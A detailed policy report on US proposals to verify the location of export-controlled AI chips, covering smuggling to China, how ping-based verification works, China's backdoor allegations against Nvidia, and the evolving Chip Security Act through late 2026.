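# The 2025 AI Action Plan's call for location verification on export-controlled chips, and what followed

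## The smuggling problem and what the plan recommended in July 2025

On 23 July 2025 the White House published the *2025 AI Action Plan*, a set of policy recommendations for keeping the United States ahead in artificial intelligence. US rules restrict where the most powerful chips for training and running AI systems may go, but smugglers had been taking them to China. The plan recommended that three government bodies look into location verification, which means any method of checking that a chip is where its seller or owner says it is.

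### The controls and the ways around them

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the rules. They work largely by setting performance thresholds, above which a chip may not go to China without a government licence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces how the rules affected the American chip designer Nvidia. The first rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, which AI developers prized. Nvidia then introduced the A800 and H800, whose slower chip-to-chip links put them just under the threshold. BIS revised the threshold in October 2023 to cover those chips as well. Nvidia next designed the H20 for China, and in the spring of 2025 the government required a licence for that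 too.

By mid-2025 a Chinese buyer could not lawfully import Nvidia's leading AI chips without a licence, and BIS reviewed applications for such chips with a "presumption of denial". Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* describes this policy as the starting point for later changes. In August BIS made an exception and approved sales of the H20.

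Buyers in many other countries could still get the same chips lawfully. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put most of the world under a licensing system with ceilings on computing power, but Commerce rescinded it in May. The controls also dealt mainly with shipment, and a Chinese company could use chips without importing them by renting them over a network in a foreign data centre, an arrangement known as remote access.

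Diversion (moving a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow) usually began in one of those other countries. The sales chain made this easy because a smuggler needed only one careless or complicit reseller. Some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and many from resellers that get their stock from a few large distributors. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe the resellers as many small firms spread around the world.

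The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considered two routes the most likely for large-scale smuggling. In the first, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in a third country and send them on to China. In the second, smugglers set up a working cloud company as a front, order large volumes directly from a server builder or chip maker, and re-export part of the delivery. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) also collects press reports of individual deals, including a $120 million order for servers holding 2,400 H100s. Some sellers labeled their shipments as tea or toys.

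CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Those chips would have supplied between 1 and 40 percent of the AI training capacity that China acquired that year, with a median of 10 percent. The figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from known cases and relies on guesses for inputs such as the number of front companies. The range is so wide that smuggling could have been a minor problem or a serious failure of the export controls.

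That uncertainty was part of the problem. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told AI Frontiers for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that BIS had "no reliable way" to know where chips ended up after the initial export. The bureau's licence applications and export filings provide a cumulative record of what left the country and who was supposed to receive it, but they don't show what is in a given building today. The general record-keeping rules do not require chip owners to keep such an inventory either.

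The law did not push sellers to fill the gap. An exporter must ask questions when a deal shows warning signs, and may not deliberately avoid learning the answers. But as Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server builders bear no responsibility for what a reseller does later unless they have "knowledge" of a planned diversion. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but catching them takes company records, inspections abroad and sometimes extradition, all of which depend on other governments. BIS had little money for this work. Its annual enforcement budget was $55 million, while CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases.

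### What the plan asked for

The plan's short passage on chip enforcement explains why adversaries should not have advanced computing power and makes two recommendations.

The first recommendation is to "explore" how location verification, using features that advanced AI chips already have or new ones, could keep the chips out of "countries of concern". Under the plan, the Commerce Department, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council are to lead this work with industry.

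The second recommendation is a new effort, under Commerce, to work with intelligence officials on enforcing chip controls worldwide. Officials would follow developments in AI computing so that the government covers every country or region where diversion may be happening. Commerce could use what they learn to expand end-use monitoring, meaning government checks, after export, on who holds a controlled product and what it is used for. The plan recommends more of these checks where the risk of diversion is high, especially in countries where BIS has no export control officer.

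Neither recommendation binds chip makers, exporters or buyers. The passage sets no deadline or budget, and no technical standard for how accurate a location check must be or who should run it. It also does not specify whether chips already abroad should be covered. The plan uses stronger language elsewhere than "explore", its verb for chip location. It would "require" federally funded research institutions to use screened suppliers of synthetic DNA, with enforcement mechanisms in place of voluntary promises, and it directs Commerce to develop new export controls on chip-making equipment.

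Press accounts made the plan's recommendation sound firmer than it was. Reuters (2025) wrote that the administration had recommended export controls that would verify where chips are, and Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, ‘Creative’ Enforcement* (2025) referred to "potentially mandating" location-tracking features. The plan recommended exploring location verification, which could lead to a mandate, but it did not recommend a mandate.

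Two members of Congress who wanted a mandate still welcomed the recommendation. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, had helped introduce the Chip Security Act in May, a bill to require location verification on controlled chips. Foster told Reuters that the recommendation "aligns closely" with the bill and that he looked forward to learning the technical details and next steps. Cotton's spokesperson, Patrick McCann, said the senator was pleased to see verification in the plan and called it a vital part of the bill. Reuters noted that neither the bills nor the plan had settled how the technology would work or how much cost it would add.

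Some technology policy experts argued that a location mandate would be hard to implement and might push trading partners towards foreign chips that lack the feature, according to Export Compliance Daily. Losing those buyers would conflict with the plan's goal of selling the United States' "full AI technology stack" to every country willing to join an American-led alliance.

Requiring location verification would not necessarily have needed an act of Congress. A month before the plan came out, CNAS had recommended location verification and closer work between Commerce and the intelligence agencies. It had also pointed out that BIS could already make periodic proof that a chip is not in China a condition of the chip's export licence. The plan included both recommendations but left out the licence condition.

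### How ping-based verification works

The plan does not name a technique. Ping-based verification dominated the discussion. It times a chip's reply to a server at a known place and infers the greatest distance the chip could be from the server. Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had worked out how to apply it to AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). Nvidia has since built location checks into its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software.

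A single check runs as follows.

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge, in effect a number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret cryptographic key that is unique to it and stored inside it, and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered this particular challenge.
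4. The server halves the elapsed time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The product is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a valid reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal took at most 2 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there over fibre would take at least 20 milliseconds. The 4-millisecond reply is therefore enough to show that the chip is not in China, which is what matters for export enforcement, even though it doesn't identify the city or building.

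An owner can make a chip seem farther from the server than it is by delaying the reply or sending it by an indirect route, but cannot make it seem nearer. That would require the chip to answer sooner than the signal can make the trip, and the chip cannot sign a challenge in advance because the challenge is unpredictable.

A smuggler could use a private fibre line with little traffic, often called dark fibre, to avoid the ordinary delays of the internet and fool a system that estimates position from typical reply times. The signal still cannot travel faster than fibre allows, so a reply from Hainan would take at least 20 milliseconds. Radio or laser links could in principle be faster, because light moves through air and space at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A cautious regulator can use that speed in the calculation instead, and the 4-millisecond reply then places the chip within 600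 kilometres of Singapore, still far from China. However, more correctly located chips would fail this stricter test, perhaps over half of them by IAPS's rough estimate, because real networks run well below the physical limit.

A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because internet traffic seldom takes the straight path and often queues on the way. IAPS gives the example of Seoul, from which the average round trip took about 356 milliseconds to Shanghai and 349 to Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. A chip that replies late may be in China or may be nearby with a bad connection.

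IAPS applied real network timings to two hypothetical chips, with the nearest landmark server in Osaka. For a chip in Tokyo, the one-way delay was 4.665 milliseconds, which put it within 933 kilometres of the server and ruled out China. For a chip that a Japanese buyer had secretly resold to Shanghai, the delay was 24.24 milliseconds, which put it within 4,848 kilometres. Shanghai is only about 1,400 kilometres from Osaka, and the larger radius covers Japan as well as much of China, so the second result did not show that the chip had left Japan. But the owner had failed to prove that it was still there, and IAPS treated that as grounds for a closer look.

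A chip's failure to respond is even weaker evidence. A smuggled chip might never respond because its new owner has cut it off from the internet. But a chip in a shipping container or a warehouse can't respond either, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, and neither can one that has broken down or that sits on a deliberately isolated network. A missing response gives an investigator a serial number to ask about. If forty chips from one reseller's order stop responding in the same week, the obvious next step is to visit the reseller's customer.

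The method requires landmark servers close enough to honest users to reply quickly. This is harder where an allowed place lies near a forbidden one. The Polish city of Gdansk, for example, is only about 100 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, and a signal can make the round trip in one millisecond. IAPS thought that several dozen servers at most would cover the world. The precision of the checks on real networks became a question in the debate over the Chip Security Act.

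The servers must be secure, since an intruder could make them report false times. The secret key must also stay inside the chip. Somebody who extracted it could load it onto an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would pass every check while the chip worked in Shenzhen. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes countering this threat by identifying each chip by physical quirks of its hardware, and reports up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key sits on the chip itself and is difficult to remove. That difficulty is probably enough to stop a reseller with a few hundred chips, but it may not stop a state.

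### GPS, audits and kill switches

GPS is poorly suited to data centres, although it seems simpler and is accurate to a few metres under an open sky. The satellite signals often do not get through the walls, and the device has to work out its own position and report it truthfully. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted, and one research team that IAPS cites built the equipment to fake them for about $200. Faked signals could cause a chip in Shanghai to report that it was in Osaka, even if nobody had tampered with the chip itself.

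Unlike a ping, an inspector can compare serial numbers with export records, examine chips that are switched off or still in their boxes, and ask who is using them. But visits are slow and expensive, and people can stage what the inspector sees. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men linked to Super Micro had conspired to smuggle servers to China, and that the scheme used non-working replicas with serial-number stickers to stand in for the missing machines. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Replicas like these would fail a timing check because they cannot sign a challenge. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using timing checks as a continuous first screen, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

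A ping-based check differs from a kill switch, which lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely. The chip answers a challenge from the landmark server and keeps working whatever the result. The server cannot control the chip or see the data on it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) makes the same distinction between a design in which an outside authority learns where a chip is and one in which the chip restricts its own operation in a forbidden place. The second design, often called geofencing or region locking, needs additional mechanisms, and AI Frontiers notes that making it secure may require more extensive changes to the chips.

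The plan mentions only locating chips, but some of the researchers who developed the idea had gone further. IAPS listed region locking among the things regulators could do with location data, and foresaw that they might one day remotely shut down or slow chips in restricted places. A foreign buyer who read the IAPS paper had some reason to wonder whether location verification would eventually lead to remote restrictions.

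## China's summons and Nvidia's rejection of kill switches, from July 2025

On 31 July 2025, eight days after the White House published the plan, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, which the company had designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its owner's control. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and within a week it published a broader argument against building any remote controls into chips.

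### The H20 and the regulator's statement

Nvidia released the H20 in late 2023 to stay within the US limits. De Zheng (2025), writing for Deutsche Welle's Chinese service, put its performance at 15 to 30 percent of the H100's, yet it accounted for 80 percent of Nvidia's revenue in China. Technology columnist Wang Xinxi, quoted by Asia Times, argued that Huawei's Ascend 910B, a domestic alternative, already had more computing power than the H20. He thought customers stayed with Nvidia because the H20 moved data faster and ran CUDA, Nvidia's widely used software platform.

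The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. Nvidia then ordered 300,000 of the chips, worth about $3.6 billion, from its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. Reuters reported the order on 29 July, and China summoned Nvidia two days later.

The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), announced the meeting in a statement, which Geopolitechs translated in *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The CAC said that serious security issues had recently come to light in Nvidia's chips. It said that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technology was already mature. It required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting material.

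The CAC published no evidence with these claims. It did not name the experts or describe a flaw or a test. The German technology site heise online wrote in *"Sophisticated" backdoors* that it knew of no confirmation that such tracking and shutdown technologies existed.

Part of the regulator's claim resembles what Americans had said publicly. In May, Representative Foster told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts agreed, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). The state broadcaster CGTN printed Foster's remark directly below the regulator's claim about experts in *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025).

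The claim about remote shutdown had much less support. Foster also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, but Reuters described this as technically harder than checking a location, and Foster said only that it was time to start discussing it. The CAC had grounds to say that American experts considered tracking feasible, but Foster's remarks did not show that Nvidia had a working shutdown mechanism, let alone that the H20 contained one.

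The H20 was also an unlikely target for the tracking the lawmakers wanted, because they were trying to find chips that should not be in China, and Nvidia had permission to sell the H20 there.

The AI Action Plan's role in the summons is uncertain. A Reuters Breakingviews column, which The Daily Star carried as *China's Nvidia pushback is only just beginning*, said the plan's wording on location verification prompted the summons. The CAC's statement mentions the lawmakers but not the plan. China's Ministry of State Security had already warned on 21 July, two days before the plan came out, that manufacturers could use backdoors in foreign chips to control devices remotely or collect data.

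A summons is usually not a penalty under Chinese law. According to Geopolitechs, the laws that the CAC cited let officials summon a company when they find significant security risks and require it to fix them. The largest possible fine on the company was 500,000 yuan, a small sum for Nvidia.

A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious than a summons. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023 and failed the company less than two months later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. Officials had not announced a review of Nvidia, but the Micron case gave Nvidia's customers a reason to hesitate.

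### Pressure on Chinese buyers

Nvidia said on the day of the summons that it had no backdoors that "would give anyone a remote way to access or control" its chips, according to *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, an Associated Press report published by CTV News. On 1 August, a People's Daily commentator demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia, Reuters reported in *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*.

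The commentator, Meng Fanzhe, wrote the piece for the Communist Party's main newspaper's account on the messaging app WeChat, with a chatty video. News outlets around the world treated it as a warning from the newspaper, but the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, pointed out that it never appeared in the printed paper. A commentary there would have signalled the leadership's agreed view. The China Media Project saw the WeChat post as a less authoritative but deliberate attempt to intimidate Nvidia.

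On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, went beyond asking for proof and alleged that Nvidia's chips might allow remote shutdown through a hardware backdoor. Reuters' *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* also reports that the account called the H20 neither advanced nor environmentally friendly and concluded that consumers could choose not to buy it.

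Officials meanwhile put more direct pressure on buyers. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. Three days later, Durdu (2025) wrote in the CGTN opinion piece *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms* that authorities had also summoned ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu to explain why they relied on the chip.

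By late 2026 official comments were mostly about trade. They came from the foreign ministry, whose spokespeople answer reporters' questions briefly, so they may not reflect the CAC's views. On 13 November a reporter asked about US efforts, including chip legislation, to stop Chinese companies from obtaining American computing power abroad. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China opposed the abuse of export controls and the disruption of global supply chains, according to *Foreign Media Say Nvidia Chips Have Appeared in a Shanghai Data Centre* (Meng Yaxu, 2026). Mao did not mention tracking or backdoors.

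On 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). No Chinese official appears to have commented publicly on the requirement in the following days. On 3 December a reporter asked Mao about an account by members of Congress that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had admitted at a hearing that some chips had been diverted to China. Mao said only that China's position on US chip controls was consistent (Sina, 2026).

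### Security concerns and the preference for domestic chips

China had security reasons to be wary even without proof of a backdoor. American lawmakers were proposing to track exported chips, and one wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Buyers also cannot easily inspect what a modern chip does. The AI expert Guo Tao, cited in Chinascope's *China Questions NVIDIA H20 Chip Security as Trust Deficit Emerges*, argued that the closed design made it hard for Nvidia to prove its innocence, and that a company's promises could not settle a question of national security. The guidance to buyers fits this explanation, since it was strictest where espionage or a sudden shutdown would do the most harm.

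Some Chinese experts were more cautious than the state media. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, discussed the damage to Nvidia "if" its chips really had backdoor risks, according to CTILS in *Experts* (2025).

Other evidence suggests that Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. Rhodium Group, a research firm, argued in *Back to the Future* that Washington's hope of keeping China dependent on American AI technology clashed with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. US officials had said openly that selling the H20 could help curb Huawei's growth in China, and Geopolitechs found that Chinese scepticism about the chip rose sharply afterwards. Yuyuan Tantian complained about the H20's age and environmental record, which would have been reasons to avoid the chip even if Nvidia had proved it was secure. Caixin Global reported in *Nvidia denies AI chip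 has backdoors* (2025) that Chinese technology companies were forming alliances to compete with Nvidia.

The two motives are hard to separate because buying domestic chips serves both. In a July warning, the Ministry of State Security suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese-designed chips and operating systems to avoid foreign backdoors. An official could have given that advice out of concern about espionage alone or to help Huawei.

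China did not refuse to buy from Nvidia altogether. On 9 November 2026 a reporter asked the foreign ministry about a Reuters report that 600,000 advanced Nvidia chips were in Hong Kong and that mainland authorities were approving them. According to Meng's *Foreign Media Say 600,000 Advanced Nvidia Chips Are About to Be Sent to Mainland China* (2026), the spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the report and referred the question to the responsible departments. If the report was right, Beijing was willing to admit Nvidia chips in large numbers, which would be strange if officials were convinced the chips had backdoors, though they could still have kept them out of sensitive work.

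### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia set out its position on 5 August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, published in English and Chinese. Reber told customers who suspected hidden controls that Nvidia's chips had none, and argued that American policymakers should not require any.

Reber argues that a control that could disable Nvidia's processors would put much more than AI training at risk, because they are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as data centres. Anyone who found or stole the means to operate the control could use it too. He calls it a single point of failure and says good security practice layers several protections so that one weakness cannot bring down the whole system. He recalls that governments and companies worked together to eliminate the Spectre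 and Meltdown flaws after researchers discovered them in computer processors, whereas a mandatory kill switch would require companies to add a weakness on purpose.

Reber cites the precedent of the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It was meant to give users strong encryption while letting the government read their messages through key escrow, in which a third party holds copies of the decryption keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip. Reber adds that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

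Reber distinguishes a hardware kill switch from the features phone owners already accept for finding a lost phone or erasing it remotely. Those features, he says, are optional software under the user's control. Nvidia offers similar software for monitoring performance and reporting faults with the customer's knowledge and consent. A kill switch in the hardware would be permanent, and the owner could not remove it. He compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

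Finally, Reber argues that if foreign customers believed American chips contained such controls, they would lose confidence in US technology, which would harm both the economy and national security. The CAC had summoned Nvidia the week before, which showed that the concern was real in at least one large market.

### How far the argument reaches location checks

Reber argues strongly against remote disabling and secret access, but he never explains why his argument should apply to a location check that the chip maker discloses. A ping-based check leaves the chip running whatever the result, so an attacker who took over a landmark server could falsify locations but could not use the check to shut down a hospital scanner.

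The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, argues in *The Chip Security Act* that a location check is not a backdoor if the owner knows about it and it runs through channels that data centres already use to manage their chips. The group says the check is not spyware either, because it does not reveal what the chip is computing. It also rejects the comparison with the Clipper programme, which put new decryption hardware into devices, used secret algorithms and gave the government access to private messages. A location check could come as a software update. Companies would run it, and would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

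These are good answers to the charge of secret access, but the group overstates its case. It quotes Nvidia's admission that software features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors, but leaves out the word "optional", which Reber put before "software". A legally required check would not be optional, even if it were only software. The group also says that the bill prohibits kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring them, which is a weaker protection.

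Nvidia's own practice has since weakened Reber's distinction as well. The company requires some neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, although the law does not.

Even a disclosed check could create security problems. Joseph Hoefer, a Washington government relations strategist quoted by Asia Times, said that any system for tracking chips would immediately become a cybersecurity vulnerability. He did not describe an attack, but one plausible risk is that somebody steals the records, which would show where many of the world's most valuable computers are. The records would therefore need good protection, but their theft would be much less dangerous than a switch that turns the computers off.

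The best argument for Nvidia's position is that mandatory location verification might lead to mandatory kill switches. Foster's plan in early May 2025 was to track chips and prevent them from booting without a proper export licence. The hardware site HotHardware, in *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips*, called the boot restriction "a kill switch of sorts". The House bill that Foster and seven colleagues introduced on 15 May required location verification, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), but left out the boot restriction.

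Foster had not given up the idea. In a talk published on 31 May, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), he paired circuitry that proves a chip's location with time-limited licences, and stressed enforcement through hardware. If a chip needs a new licence to keep working, the issuer can disable it by not renewing the licence.

A location requirement would also make that second step easier. It would give each chip a reliable way to prove its identity and a routine for responding to an outside server, both of which a licensing system could use. Chip makers would still have to build the part that stops the chip, and Congress or a regulator would have to require it. Opponents could fight that requirement then, but Nvidia would already have lost one of its practical objections. Nvidia had also heard a sponsor of the bill describe the two measures together.

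Foreign buyers may react to location checks before they know whether remote shutdown will follow. The CAC mentioned tracking and remote shutdown in the same sentence when Congress had passed neither, and Chinese companies were soon under pressure to avoid the H20. This supports Reber's point about trust, even for location checks that are technically harmless. It is weaker evidence about buyers in Europe or the Gulf, whose governments have no equivalent of Huawei to promote.

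## The Chip Security Act in Congress, May 2025 to December 2026

The Chip Security Act would legally require what the AI Action Plan asked officials to explore. In early December 2026 it was not yet law. Congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence policy bill, but had not released the final text. Since May 2025, successive versions of the Chip Security Act had given the Commerce Department more time and more freedom to decide what chip owners would have to do.

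### What the bills first required

Senator Cotton introduced the Senate bill, S. 1705, in May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House companion, H.R. 3447, on 15 May. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, lists four Republicans and four Democrats as original House sponsors.

The bills gave Commerce 180 days from enactment to write two rules. One would require covered chips to have security mechanisms that "implement location verification" before export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The other would require licence holders to report promptly to BIS if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was not at the place named in the licence application, had gone to a different user, or showed signs of tampering.

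The location rule would apply when a chip moved, so it would cover chips sold after it took effect. It would cover a chip already running in a foreign data centre only if someone later moved or transferred it.

### A choice of methods

The first loosening appears in the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft substitute dated 15 July 2025, eight days before the White House published its plan. The draft extended both deadlines to a year. It also spelled out what would count as a chip security mechanism. The House bill as introduced, which congress.wiki reproduces, had defined the term only as a software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. The draft added examples:

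- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that all its chips are accounted for and under its secure control;
- ping-based verification through a trusted landmark server;
- other methods that Commerce decides can locate a chip with "significant confidence".

An "or" joins the items, so Commerce could accept any one of them. An American cloud company with data centres abroad might comply by certifying its own inventory, without its chips ever having to respond to a ping.

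In August Huizenga tried to attach the bill to that year's NDAA. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) kept the one-year deadline and the list of methods, but changed the July draft's "implement" to "permits", so the mechanism would only have to make location verification possible.

Both texts limited Commerce to methods that were "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so it could not base its first rule on a technology still in development. The 2026 versions kept that limit. The August amendment was marked as a discussion draft, and its drafters had left a query in the margin of one clause: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The attempt failed, and the bill was still in committee seven months later.

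### The 2026 versions

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Huizenga's press release *UNANIMOUS*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) described a voice vote, but the official action line reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* also records 42–0. Bloomberg Government noted that the indictment in the Super Micro smuggling case a week earlier had given the bill new urgency.

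Supporters presented the bill as a way to carry out the AI Action Plan. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, said it advanced the plan "by implementing location verification", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Huizenga added that the bill had benefited from the administration's technical assistance and from industry feedback.

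The committee's text called for "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable", and no longer asked for location verification specifically. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes these passages and compares them with the May 2025 bill.

In June Huizenga tried again to add chip security provisions to the NDAA. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would first have Commerce identify possible mechanisms, analyse their costs and recommend a set that is technically feasible and cost-effective. Commerce would then have to require mechanisms only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in its report.

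| Version | What Commerce must require | Deadline | Reports to BIS | Later upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bills | Mechanisms that "implement location verification" | 180 days | Required | Required if Commerce finds them appropriate |
| July 2025 draft | The same, with audits, certifications or pings as options | One year | Required | Required if Commerce finds them appropriate |
| August 2025 amendment | A mechanism that "permits location verification" | One year | Required | Required if Commerce identifies any |
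| March 2026 substitute | "Reliable verification", "to the maximum extent practicable" | One year | Final rule "includes" them | Optional |
| June 2026 amendment | "Reliable verification", so far as Commerce's recommendations support it | One year | Final rule "may include" them | Optional |

The reporting duty changed the most. The 2025 texts required a licence holder to report only on obtaining credible information. The March text was stricter in one respect, requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip had not been diverted. A chip that stopped responding would eventually have led to a report. The June amendment kept this wording but let Commerce decide whether to impose the duty at all.

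The 2026 reporting provision is also narrower because it covers only diversion to a "destination of concern", which the June text defines as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names. The 2025 duty also covered chips that went to the wrong buyer in a third country, which is how diversion usually begins.

The June amendment also expands some of Commerce's powers. The 2025 texts allowed the department to keep a record of each chip's location and user, and to demand the necessary information from licence holders. The amendment extends that second power to cover anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding the chips, which could include the resellers whom BIS struggles to see. Keeping the record is still optional, though Rehman, who supports the bill, wants it to be compulsory.

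Commerce could also waive the requirements more easily. Under the August 2025 amendment, it first had to issue a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad, and then find that the rule had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. The June amendment drops that step and instead requires Commerce to find, in consultation with three other departments, that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers have not solved the problem of foreign chips. Commerce would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days before a waiver, up from seven.

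If Congress enacted the June text in late December 2026, Commerce's report would be due in July 2027, its proposed regulations in September and the final rule in December. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and two more to require them, if it chose to. Rehman finds these periods far too long and urges Commerce to treat them as upper limits.

Rehman also objects that the bill does not require its "periodic" audits to be unannounced, whereas nuclear inspectors make surprise visits. Rehman has no legal training, but this reading of the bill is sound. Commerce could still require surprise visits in its regulations.

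### Kill switches

No version of the bill requires a kill switch. The May 2025 text came closest, because it required Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If Commerce had found such a method appropriate, it would have had to require it within two years. The study would also have covered "workload verification methods", which check what kind of computation a chip is running. By August, the bill no longer included either item.

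The July draft and both of Huizenga's amendments state that nothing in them directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". They also do not direct Commerce to require new hardware for location checks. The June amendment adds that it does not limit Commerce's other enforcement powers under export-control law. A future administration that wanted remote shutdown could therefore still use any authority it already had to pursue it.

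### The route through the defence bill

Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often try to attach bills to it that might otherwise stall. Huizenga submitted the June amendment to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments reach the floor, but submission did not make it part of the bill. The House passed its NDAA in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). It is unconfirmed whether that text contains the Chip Security Act.

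The bill's path through the Senate was clearer but also incomplete. In mid-July it was due to go into the manager's amendment to the NDAA, a package of changes from the senators in charge of that legislation. A news report reprinted in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) says the package would also contain the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chip-making equipment. The White House had not taken a public position on the three bills. Senate Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the NDAA because of its cost and the war with Iran, so senators could not yet vote on the package.

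By mid-October the full House had passed its 2027 defense authorization bill, while the Senate's version had only cleared committee. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares those two texts. Including a bill in a planned floor package does not add it to the committee's version or mean that the Senate has passed it.

Leaders of the two chambers held the decisive talks. On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico, which called this a significant endorsement of measures that committee members "want included". *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting,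 says that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed.

The agreement was therefore a strong sign that the Chip Security Act would be in the final NDAA, but both chambers still had to pass that bill and the president had to sign it. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied, with White House backing, to remove another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence package.

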